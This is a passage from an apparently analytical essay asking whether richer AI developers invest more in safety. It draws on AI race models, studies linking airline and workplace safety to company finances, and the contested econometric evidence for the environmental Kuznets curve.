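With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes 20 percent of full precautions, and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises the leader's precautions to 40 percent.

This formula doesn't include the leader's wealth. Money makes the leader more careful if it widens the lead. If investment makes every team equally more capable, the lead and the risk stay the same. If it helps the second team catch up, the leader cuts its precautions. By this logic, an investment boom that funds several frontier developers at once gives little reason to expect more safety.

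Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. When capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 1, the probability of disaster is 83 percent with two teams and 92 percent with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, this lowers the probability of disaster from 83 percent to 75 percent.

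Later work on races between states found that a large lead doesn't always bring restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If hostility is high and the laggard is capable, it may deploy the technology even while behind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a related model of military technology and concludes that races are usually more dangerous when a small performance advantage greatly improves the chance of winning.

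A leader might also offer its rival a deal to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

### When more money makes a race safer

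Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more companies, so that each has less, shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more likely to end in disaster when it comes.

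Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on how many companies are competing. With few rivals, extra resources can reduce the risk because developers have room to work on safety as well as capability, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's (2026) account of the research. Beyond a critical number of companies, extra resources increase the risk. Companies then keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A rival's disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

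This result comes closest to a Kuznets curve for companies, since it includes a condition under which wealth makes developers safer. But the condition concerns the number of competitors, and rapid growth tends to attract more of them. If new companies enter as existing ones get rich, the added competition could cancel the safety gains from wealth.

Wealth plays an even smaller role in the decision of when to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that improve a technology until they decide to stop, where every improvement risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company weighs the percentage by which further development would raise its future profits against the chance of ruin. If another month of work would add 3 percent to those profits at a 2 percent risk of ruin, the company continues, whether it earns $1 billion a year or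 $100 billion. Wealth would make a company stop sooner only if further progress raised a larger company's profits by a smaller percentage. This is quite possible, but it isn't guaranteed when each new generation of models opens new markets.

If each company immediately sees when the other stops, development ends no later than the point where the two percentages are equal. If they find out too slowly, it is possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. If each company thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, both may keep developing until disaster, even though both would prefer to stop together. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too.

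The turning point can even be reversed, with companies becoming less cautious as danger grows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two companies that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. When the companies are level with each other and only slightly ahead of safety knowledge, they pause and let it catch up. When they are far ahead of it, they race. In this model, each further step ahead of safety knowledge adds no more danger than the one before, and may add less, so a company that is already far ahead may add little danger by continuing. Pausing is easier to sustain if the companies take society's losses into account.

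*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can lead companies to deploy prematurely, but that they may also hold back to learn at no cost from their rivals' experiments.

### How much speed the race adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the difference between racing and cooperating for three companies moving from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule set their research effort to maximise their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

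The gap in risk between these outcomes has two causes. Each company bears only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and each is more likely to win the market if it arrives early. Removing the contest for the market first closes more than 90 percent of the gap. But its share depends on which cause is removed first, and when Gan averages over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent. At a lower starting risk of 25 percent, the average is 44 percent.

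Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the model's other forces do not, and nobody has measured its strength separately. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce that half share.

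In Gan's model, companies start by devoting 5 percent of their compute to safety. Forcing all of them to raise this to 25 percent while they keep racing reduces the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent. A company could therefore increase its safety share fivefold and look like a clear case of the Kuznets hypothesis, but its safety share would still be very far from adequate. One company slowing down alone also reduces the risk much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

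Many race models fix safety spending in advance, so they provide little insight into how much companies would choose to spend. Gan holds safety effort constant, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* holds the pace of safety progress constant. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes one rate of safety learning for all players, though it sketches an extension in which each chooses its own investment, with diminishing returns.

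### Taking compute from customers or from research

A company that wants more compute for safety has to take it from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asked whether it should come from serving customers or from capability research. In the paper, a regulator chooses for a single company and wants the lowest risk for a given loss of service to customers. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent in serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and the same 18-month scenario determines the dangers.

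Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later hazard. When safety gets 5 percent of compute, the starting share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A unit of compute supports the same amount of safety work whether it is taken from capability research or from customers. Taking it from research also delays the dangerous models, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, although the company spends longer at each level of danger. On balance, a unit taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers. But each percentage point taken from research postpones the end of the process by 0.11 months, and customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will no longer need.

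The better source of extra safety compute therefore depends on what share of all compute customers could use after the research is finished, and the dividing line is 63.5 percent. If customers could then use 95 percent, they would lose a lot from delay, so the extra safety compute should come from their present share. If they could use no more than their original 45 percent, they would lose little from it, and some should also come from capability research.

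Gan allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The table shows what this loss makes possible if customers provide all of the extra safety compute.

| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% early on, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

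If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the last policy reduces it to about 14 percent. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point at this budget, but by much more if customers can be asked to give up more.

Whether to take the compute from capability research or from customers depends more on the assumptions than these risk figures do. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, slowing it causes little delay, and it becomes the better source regardless of what customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from research. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so research's true share may be below 64 percent. Customers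 become the better source if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, because extra time then brings more exposure to danger than useful knowledge.

In the growth models, safety's share of spending rises as people get richer, but in this model the company should devote the largest share of its compute to safety at the start, when it has the least, and then shift toward serving customers. Safety knowledge gained early protects the company from then on, and early compute is worth less to customers because the models are still weak.

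This pattern depends on three assumptions that a critic could reasonably reject: that lost services count equally at every date, however well served customers already are; that the danger ends after the 18 months; and that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not its amount. Under other assumptions, a falling safety share might not be the best policy. But a company that started with a high enough share wouldn't necessarily be reckless to cut it over time.

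The company in Gan's paper has no aims of its own and carries out the regulator's plan. A real company that moved compute to safety would lose sales if the compute came from serving customers and fall behind rivals if it came from research, while the benefit would go mostly to other people.

### Airlines, factories and power plants

In industries with long accident records, economists have tested whether better-off companies are safer. The results partly support the idea, mainly for companies that are short of money.

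Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the yearly accidents of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and taxes as a share of sales) in the previous year. Rose adjusted for the number and length of flights, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and conditions common to all airlines in a given year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, was followed by 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At early-1980s accident rates, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

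That estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It becomes larger and more precise when each airline is compared only with itself over time, so good management is unlikely to explain both the profits and the safety. When Rose separated airlines by size, the effect was strongest for the smaller ones and there was no clear effect for the largest, but the estimates were too imprecise to be certain that the groups differed. The difference was clear in data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, a margin one percentage point higher went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported more incidents when profits were higher.

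The effect of profits was also small compared with the general improvement in safety. In one version of the analysis, Rose found that accident rates fell by about 7 percent a year regardless of profits, as technology and other conditions changed. A large rise in an airline's profit margin had about the same effect as one year of that improvement.

A later study by Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU News reports that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Airlines close to their goal were the most dangerous, perhaps because a small saving could determine whether they reached it.

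Caskey and Ozel (2017) found something similar in workplaces. Injury rates were higher at companies whose earnings met or only just beat stock-market analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Managers who need a little more profit to meet the forecast can get it by cutting safety work, since outsiders have trouble seeing the cut.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, examined whether a shortage of money causes injuries. They matched injury records from individual American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the finances of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount relative to its assets, injuries rose the next year by 5.6 percent of the average rate. Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself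 over time, so other differences between companies may explain it.

To better test whether cash flow affects injuries, Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that changed cash flow at some companies but not others: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis, and large swings in oil prices. Injuries fell when cash flow increased and rose when it decreased, especially at companies with a lot of debt. The estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow lowers the injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 percentage points. Cohn and Wardlaw can't rule out hidden differences between the companies, but those differences would need to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

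Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors push it to cut costs. However, Cohn and Wardlaw cite an earlier study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, although its sample was small and it counted violations, not injuries.

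The nuclear industry shows that a stronger profit motive need not make a company less safe. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied American reactors after electricity markets were opened to competition and regulated utilities sold about half of them to independent power producers. The study compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. On most measures, it found no evidence that safety got worse, and on some safety improved, though critics had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. A reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown, so an owner that depends on electricity sales has good reason to prevent many of the faults that also threaten safety.

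### How far this carries over to AI

Most of this evidence is about companies escaping a shortage of money, not rich companies getting richer. It suggests that a developer under financial strain might cut safety work first, because the benefits come late and are hard to see. It gives little reason to think that a company with tens of billions of dollars would become more careful if it had twice as much, and Rose's findings on the largest airlines are a reason not to assume it would. In 2005, an explosion at the Texas City refinery of BP, one of the richest companies in the world, killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, investigators blamed it partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

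The findings on profit targets may apply better to AI developers. They imply that pressure to meet a target can affect safety investment more than wealth does. This pressure will increase for any developer that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has filed to do.

Companies in these industries bear a much larger share of the harm from an accident than an AI company would bear in a catastrophe. Passengers avoid an airline after a crash, insurers raise its premiums, and workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1 percent lower for each typical increase in its injury rate. AI companies face the same kind of penalty for everyday failures, such as leaking customer data or deleting a user's files, so growing revenue could well make their products more reliable, but it would do much less to protect people who never bought them.

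Regulators also inspect airlines and nuclear reactors, and Rose suggests that closer federal control may be one reason profits made no clear difference to safety at the largest carriers. When rules keep a company safer than it would choose to be, its safety record doesn't show how much it would have spent without them.

Companies in these industries also know far more about how well their safety spending works. American workplaces recorded over 3.5 million injuries and illnesses a year when Cohn and Wardlaw wrote, enough for a company to learn which precautions work. Nobody has comparable records for catastrophic AI accidents, so a developer has to guess p0 and k. In the example of a company worth $1,000 billion, lowering the guess for k from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the best safety budget from $23 billion to zero.

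## What the pollution data showed

Economists have tested the Kuznets hypothesis longest on pollution, estimating the curve for more than thirty years with measurements from dozens of countries. Their estimates of the income at which sulphur pollution peaks range from about $3,000 to more than $100,000 per person. The estimates differ mostly because the studies used different data and statistical methods, and many of the same problems would affect a test on AI companies.

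### The first estimates

Grossman and Krueger used readings from the Global Environmental Monitoring System, a worldwide network of urban air monitors sponsored by the World Health Organization and the United Nations. Stern reports that in their 1991 paper, levels of sulphur dioxide and fine smoke peaked at a national income of about $4,000 to $5,000 per person, in 1985 dollars. Suspended particles declined with income even among poor countries.

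In 1995, they found that most pollutants peaked below $8,000. For sulphur dioxide, they had 1,352 annual readings from 239 monitoring sites in 42 countries, taken between 1977 and 1988. Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson, in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2002), give the equation they used:

P = b1·G + b2·G² + b3·G³ + b4·L + b5·L² + b6·L³ + other factors

P is the concentration of the pollutant at a site, G is the country's income per person that year, and L is its average income per person over the previous three years. The other factors include the year, population density and whether the site was near the coast. The cubed terms allow the curve to bend twice, as it did for sulphur dioxide. Concentrations peaked at an income of about $4,000 per person, fell, and began to rise again at about $13,500, which the richest countries in the data had already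 passed.

For the World Bank's 1992 report, Shafik and Bandyopadhyay studied ten environmental problems. Local air pollution followed the upside-down U, peaking at incomes between $3,000 and $4,000. As incomes rose, clean water and sanitation improved steadily, but rivers got dirtier, and municipal waste and carbon dioxide per person kept rising. Deforestation had no relation to income. Panayotou named the environmental Kuznets curve in 1993. Holtz-Eakin and Selden confirmed in 1995 that carbon dioxide emissions rise with income.

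Some commentators drew strong conclusions from the early results. Bruce Bartlett suggested in a 1994 *Wall Street Journal* article, cited by Harbaugh and colleagues, that environmental regulation might be making the environment worse by slowing growth. The World Bank's report implied that growth would soon reduce several kinds of damage, because their turning points were close to the world's average income. But a small number of rich people pulled up that average, and most people lived on much less. Stern notes that even simulations that assumed the curve held showed global environmental damage rising for a long time.

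### Calculating a turning point

Most later studies used a simpler equation in natural logarithms:

ln E = a + t + b1·ln Y + b2·(ln Y)²

E is pollution per person and Y is income per person. The term a varies by country and t varies by year, but b1 and b2 are the same for all countries. Using this equation therefore means assuming that growth affects pollution in the same way in all countries with the same income.

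If income rises by 1 percent, pollution changes by about b1 + 2·b2·ln Y percent. At the turning point this change is zero, so ln Y = −b1/(2·b2), and

Y = exp(−b1/(2·b2))

The turning point is a peak if b2 is negative. For example, if b1 is 5.5 and b2 is −0.3, the turning point is exp(9.17), or about $9,600. With these values, a 1 percent rise in income brings 0.7 percent more pollution at an income of $3,000 and 0.7 percent less at $30,000.

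If b2 is −0.25 instead, the turning point becomes exp(11), or about $60,000. Because the formula contains an exponential, a modest error in one coefficient can produce a very large error in the estimated turning point.

The equation also yields a turning point whether or not the data contain one, as long as b2 isn't exactly zero. Plassmann and Khanna (2007) warned that a turning point may be an artefact of the equation's form, and that many researchers never check how precisely they have estimated it. In 2014, for example, Chow and Li claimed conclusive evidence of a curve for carbon dioxide because their b2 was negative and highly statistically significant. Stern points out that their average turning point was an income of $378,000 per person, so in practice emissions rose with income everywhere.

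### More countries, higher peaks

Selden and Song (1994) studied countries' total emissions instead of the air in particular cities. They found that emissions peaked at much higher incomes than in the earlier studies, ranging from $7,114 for carbon monoxide to $13,383 for nitrogen oxides in 1990 dollars. Most of their data came from members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries. Cole, Rayner and Bates, in *The environmental Kuznets curve* (1997), also relied on OECD countries for sulphur. List and Gallet (1999) used data from American states going back to 1929, when incomes were far lower, and found that sulphur emissions peaked at an income more than twice as high.

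*Is there an environmental Kuznets curve for sulfur?* (Stern and Common, 2001) used a more representative sample of over 70 countries from 1960 to 1990. The table shows some of the sulphur turning points that *The Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Stern, 2003) collected from these and other studies.

| Study | Measure | Places | Peak, in 1990 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panayotou | Emissions | 55 rich and poor countries | $3,137 |
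| Grossman and Krueger (1991) | Concentrations | Up to 52 cities in 32 countries | $4,772–5,965 |
| Cole and colleagues | Emissions | 11 OECD countries | $8,232 |
| Selden and Song | Emissions | 22 OECD and 8 developing countries | $10,391–10,620 |
| List and Gallet | Emissions | American states | $22,675 |
| Stern and Common | Emissions | More than 70 rich and poor countries | $101,166 |

The peak tends to occur at a higher income when researchers include a wider range of incomes. Panayotou's low figure, from a study that covered only two years, is an exception. When Stern and Common used only the OECD countries, the peak was about $9,000. When they used all the countries, emissions kept rising with income. When they analysed year-to-year changes instead of levels, emissions rose with income in both samples. They concluded that emissions had fallen because of the passage of time, not because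 of higher income.

Countries can appear to follow a Kuznets curve even when growth raises emissions in all of them, if the richer ones grow more slowly. According to figures in Stern's 2015 review, 1 percent of economic growth raises sulphur emissions by about 0.85 percent in a country with average income, while other changes lower them by about 1 percent a year. If the same figures held everywhere, emissions would fall slightly in a rich country growing by 1 percent a year and rise by about 4 percent a year in a middle-income country growing by 6 percent.

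### Corrected measurements

Harbaugh and colleagues reproduced Grossman and Krueger's sulphur dioxide result exactly, then applied the same equation to a newer version of the monitoring data. The old files contained obvious duplicates, including 76 of the 488 smoke readings. Old and new sulphur dioxide readings that appeared to be for the same place and year had a correlation of only 0.75.

Corrected data for the same cities and years almost turned the curve upside down. As income rose, sulphur dioxide fell at first, began to rise at about $7,000 and peaked at about $14,000. Adding more cities and ten more years of data moved the peak to about $20,000.

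Harbaugh and colleagues also tried other reasonable versions of the equation, such as adding trade and democracy or using ten years of past income instead of three. Most versions produced a U-shaped curve, with the least sulphur dioxide at an income of around $10,000. They doubted this shape too, since a country with no economic activity should have no pollution from it. Two versions put the peak at a negative income.

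The results depended as much on the choice of countries as on the equation. The United States and Canada supplied almost a third of the sulphur dioxide readings. Without them, sulphur dioxide fell steadily as income rose, but among countries with incomes above $8,000 it increased steadily with income. Smoke and suspended particles still followed an upside-down U in the new data, but the income at which they peaked varied widely. Harbaugh and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not show whether growth makes the air cleaner or dirtier.

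### Income, time and coincidence

Income and emissions both tend to drift in one direction for decades, and two drifting series can appear related even when they are not. Verbeke and De Clercq (2006) randomly generated many artificial series and found an apparent Kuznets curve in 40 percent of cases.

Economists guard against such coincidences by testing for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between two drifting series. Perman and Stern (2003) applied these tests to sulphur emissions in 74 countries. They found cointegration in about half of the countries, but many of those countries' curves were the wrong way up, and the tests strongly rejected a single curve for all countries.

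According to Stern, Wagner (2008) objected that the standard tests were unsuitable because they aren't designed for equations that include the square of a drifting variable, and because they assume that events in one country are unrelated to events in another. When Wagner used methods that avoid both problems, sulphur and carbon emissions rose with income across the whole income range, after accounting for the passage of time.

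However, Vollebergh and colleagues (2009) pointed out that the data alone cannot separate the effects of income and time on emissions, so doing so requires an assumption. The standard equation assumes that time affects all countries equally. If cleaner technology reaches rich countries first, the equation may attribute its benefits to their income.

Stern (2010) tried to avoid this problem by averaging each country's figures over the whole period and comparing the averages. Worldwide, a country with 1 percent more income emitted about 1.1 percent more sulphur and 1.5 percent more carbon. In the OECD, the figures were 0.7 and 1.6 percent. None of these estimates suggests that richer countries emit less, but with this method it is easy to mistake the effects of other lasting differences between countries for effects of income. The method also relies entirely on comparisons between countries,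 which Deacon and Norman had criticised as a guide to how any one country will change.

### Which curves survived

In his 2004 review, Stern wrote that the results had "a very flimsy statistical foundation". His 2015 review, published in a journal in 2017, uses a method less vulnerable to data series that drift over time. It compares each country's average growth in pollution over several decades with its average economic growth, and checks whether growth has a different effect in richer countries. It also accounts for pollution's tendency to grow more slowly where it is already high.

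| Pollutant | Change in pollution with 1% growth, at average income | Turning point, in 2005 dollars | Standard error of turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | +0.89% | $2.6 million | $9.2 million |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions | +0.85% | $101,000 | $178,000 |
| Industrial greenhouse gas emissions | +0.85% | None | – |
| Other greenhouse gas emissions | +0.45% | None | – |
| Fine particles in the air | +0.01% | $7,018 | $5,414 |

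For carbon and sulphur dioxide, the standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty, is larger than the turning point, and both turning points are higher than any income in the data. Anjum, Burke and colleagues (2014), the source of both estimates, found no statistically significant Kuznets effect for either gas in their full sample. Only fine particles have a turning point at an income that many countries have reached, and that estimate is also imprecise.

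Some later work is more favourable to the curve. *Corruption and the environmental Kuznets Curve* finds a curve for sulphur in a wide range of countries, with later turning points where corruption is worse. If this is right, earlier researchers may have failed to find a common turning point because countries don't share one. But if the peak depends on corruption, a government cannot use the curve to predict pollution at a given income unless it also knows how its institutions will change.

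*Carbon Emissions and Economic Growth* (Sheldon, 2019) repeated Holtz-Eakin and Selden's analysis of carbon dioxide with nearly 20 more years of data and 45 more countries. The original results held up "surprisingly well". Although emissions per person peaked at a lower income than in the original analysis, Sheldon judged the original forecasts too optimistic and predicted higher total emissions up to the middle of the century. Emissions might decline late in the century, depending on population growth and how quickly poor countries catch up.

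Brock and Taylor point to the United States, where emissions of most major pollutants rose and then fell. They write that a graph of these emissions over time could show income instead of years, since American income per person grew by about 2 percent a year. They see the graph as strong confirmation of the curve. But because income grew so steadily, the graph can't show whether Americans cut pollution because they got richer or because better technology and stricter laws arrived over the same years.

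Harbaugh and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory makes an upside-down U plausible. Most countries may not have been rich enough to reach the peak, or the monitors may have been too few and too inaccurate to reveal it. They also note that if pollution ever falls as a country grows, it must have risen earlier, so any country where it falls will show some sort of upside-down U. Finding one in a single country is therefore weak evidence that wealth reliably reduces pollution.

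The evidence that pollution falls at higher incomes is strongest for particles and smoke in city air. For carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases, the evidence points clearly to emissions rising with income. Sulphur emissions fell in many rich countries, but in most of the stronger tests, changes over time explain the decline rather than income itself.

### Testing AI companies in the same way

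According to *The Ups and Downs of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, the same shape may appear wherever something people want has a harmful side effect. AI fits that description, but the kind of harm matters. In 1997, Cole, Rayner and Bates found meaningful curves only for local air pollutants. Problems with wider effects either kept growing with income or had high and very uncertain turning points. Stern considers this natural, because a country that cleans up its own smog gets the benefit, though he adds that the contrast may partly reflect different samples. At least one study limited to OECD countries found a curve for carbon dioxide.

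For an AI company, the closest equivalent to smog is a fault that drives away its own customers. If such faults became rarer, we would still know little about the dangers to everyone else.

Concentrations and total emissions can also move in opposite directions. As countries develop, people and factories first crowd into a few cities and later spread out, so the air in the worst places can improve while the country as a whole emits more. Similarly, if the rate of harmful AI responses halved while use of the models grew tenfold, there would be five times as much harm. In the United States, sulphur dioxide emissions per unit of output began to fall about 25 years before total emissions did, according to Brock and Taylor. A falling rate of AI incidents could therefore be an early sign of a turning point, but nobody could say that the danger had peaked until the total fell too.

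A study that tracks only one harm can miss the harms that replace it. Stern describes how the main air pollution problem in rich countries shifted from particles to sulphur and nitrogen oxides, and then to carbon dioxide. Similarly, a company might nearly eliminate its chatbots' failures while its newer agents, which act on their own, fail in different ways. Researchers who tracked only the chatbot failures would find a convincing Kuznets curve.

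The pollution equations also treat income as given. Stern, Common and Barbier objected in *Economic growth and environmental degradation* (1996) that environmental damage can reduce production. Safety may likewise affect an AI company's wealth. A reputation for care might attract business customers, and a serious accident might drive them away. If safer companies turned out to be richer, their wealth might be the result of their caution instead of its cause.

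These problems would be harder to solve for AI than for pollution because there are so few AI companies to compare. A graph of one company's wealth and safety spending would have the same weakness as Brock and Taylor's graph of American pollution. Random trends could also produce a convincing curve, as they did for Verbeke and De Clercq.

Forecasting is harder still. Harbaugh and colleagues drew the sulphur dioxide curve in two ways and got similar shapes at incomes between $5,000 and $15,000, where most of their data lay, but very different shapes outside that range. An economist forecasting Mexico's pollution at twice its income could at least look at countries that were already that rich. Nobody can do this for the leading AI developer, because no company has yet had to manage more capable models.

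## What made pollution fall where it did

Records from individual industries and the history of particular laws show why pollution fell more clearly than the cross-country statistics do. In American manufacturing, which economists have studied most closely, stricter regulation explains most of the fall, while higher productivity and the movement of industry abroad explain little.

### Scale, composition and technique

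A country's pollution changes when the country produces more (the scale effect), produces a different mix of goods (the composition effect) or makes the same goods more cleanly (the technique effect). Suppose a country makes 50 units of steel, each causing 3 tons of pollution, and 50 units of furniture, each causing 1 ton. Its output then doubles, steel's share of output falls from 50 to 40 percent, and both industries install cleaner equipment.

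| Change | Steel | Furniture | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 units at 3 tons | 50 units at 1 ton | 200 tons |
| Output doubles | 100 units at 3 tons | 100 units at 1 ton | 400 tons |
| Steel's share falls | 80 units at 3 tons | 120 units at 1 ton | 360 tons |
| Production gets cleaner | 80 units at 1 ton | 120 units at 0.5 tons | 140 tons |

Scale added 200 tons, composition removed 40 and technique removed 220, so pollution fell by 30 percent while output doubled. With any number of products, the calculation is

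Z = X·(κ1·e1 + κ2·e2 + …)

where Z is total pollution, X is total output, κ (kappa) is each product's share of output and e is the pollution from each unit of it.

The cause of a decline in pollution determines whether other countries can repeat it. Levinson points out in *A Direct Estimate of the Technique Effect* that if rich countries got cleaner by sending their dirtiest factories abroad, poorer countries would eventually need somewhere even more polluted to send theirs. But any country can adopt a cleaner way of making steel once someone has developed it.

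### Why American factories got cleaner

Levinson (2009), in *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from US Manufacturing*, calculated how much American factories would have polluted if every industry had kept its original pollution per dollar of output. According to Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021), in *Globalization and the Environment*, manufacturing output grew by 24 percent between 1987 and 2001, while air pollution fell by about 25 percent on average. Pollution therefore ended 49 percentage points below where growth alone would have taken it. A shift towards cleaner industries accounts for 13 of those points, only about 4 of which come from increased imports. The other 36 points are the technique effect, the fall in pollution per dollar of output within industries.

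This method counts as technique whatever the other causes leave unexplained, including any error in measuring them. To avoid this, Levinson's later study directly measured changes in pollution per dollar for more than 400 industries between 1990 and 2008. Sulphur dioxide per dollar of manufacturing output fell by 74 percent. It would still have fallen by 68 or 71 percent if every industry's share of output had stayed fixed at its 1990 or 2008 level, respectively. Across six air pollutants, technique explained more than 90 percent of the improvement. The industries that cleaned up most had also grown as a share of manufacturing, which is evidence against the idea that cleaning up drove them out of the country.

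None of this explains why factories changed their methods. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, tried to separate the effects of regulation, productivity and trade over the same years, when factory emissions of the main air pollutants fell by 60 percent. In their model, each company divides its workers between making goods and reducing pollution, and pays a tax on every ton it emits. The United States had no such tax, but the model uses it to represent the combined burden of hundreds of overlapping standards and permit schemes.

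Shapiro and Walker inferred the size of this tax from what companies did. In the model, if an industry's emissions per dollar of sales fall by half, the tax must have doubled. For nitrogen oxides, it roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008. They then calculated what would have happened if only one influence had changed since 1990. Foreign competition alone would have reduced nitrogen oxide emissions by about 5 percent. Changes in American productivity and export costs would have made almost no difference by 2008. Regulation alone would have produced most of the actual decline of nearly 50 percent.

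Productivity had only a small effect on total pollution, even though a plant that is 10 percent more productive typically emits about 10 percent less pollution per dollar of output. This is because when a factory needs fewer workers and materials for the same output, those resources go into making something else, which also pollutes. Comparing more and less productive companies can therefore greatly overstate how much general productivity growth will reduce total pollution.

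Because the tax is calculated from emissions, anything else that made companies pollute less per dollar, such as cheaper filters or complaints from neighbours, could look like regulation. Shapiro and Walker ran two checks for this. In 2003 a permit market for nitrogen oxides began in the eastern states, and the inferred tax on the industries it covered rose by about 230 percent relative to the others. The two groups had shown no clear difference beforehand. They also calculated the tax for carbon dioxide, which American law hardly regulated at the time. That tax fell by about 4 percent, while the tax for most other pollutants rose by 100 to 250 percent.

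Both checks suggest that the method detects regulation, though regulation's exact share of the decline is less certain. Shapiro and Walker attributed 75 percent or more of the decline to regulation in a 2015 version of their paper, but in later versions they say only that regulation explains most of it.

The carbon comparison also suggests that wealth alone is not enough. The same companies, in the same country and with the same growing incomes, cut the pollutants that the law restricted but did little about carbon, which it didn't restrict. Wealth could still matter indirectly, if richer voters demand stricter laws. Antweiler and others studied city air in many countries and estimated that 1 percent more income per person lowered sulphur dioxide concentrations by about 1.5 percent through cleaner production, according to Copeland and colleagues. If that is right, income can reduce pollution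 a great deal, but largely by changing what governments require.

### Did dirty industry move abroad?

Strict pollution rules do push some production abroad. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose abatement costs had risen most, and these costs explained about a tenth of the change in trade. Copeland and colleagues also cite a study finding that Canadian air quality standards reduced the average affected exporter's export revenue by about 20 percent.

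There is little evidence for the much bigger claim that dirty industry as a whole has gathered in countries with weak rules. NBER's *Does the U.S. Outsource Polluting Industries?* summarises research by Ederington, Levinson and Minier, who found that American imports from developing countries grew by 344 percent, while imports of pollution-intensive goods from them grew much more slowly. Levinson's *Are Developed Countries Outsourcing Pollution?* (2023) reports that rich countries' imports have shifted towards cleaner industries, and finds no evidence that regulation causes outsourcing.

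One reason may be that heavy industry needs a lot of capital, which rich countries have. The savings from moving to a country where polluting is cheaper have to outweigh that advantage, as well as the costs of transport and of leaving suppliers behind. In the study by Antweiler and others, trade changed the mix of industries only slightly, and if anything it made the mix dirtier in rich countries and cleaner in poor ones.

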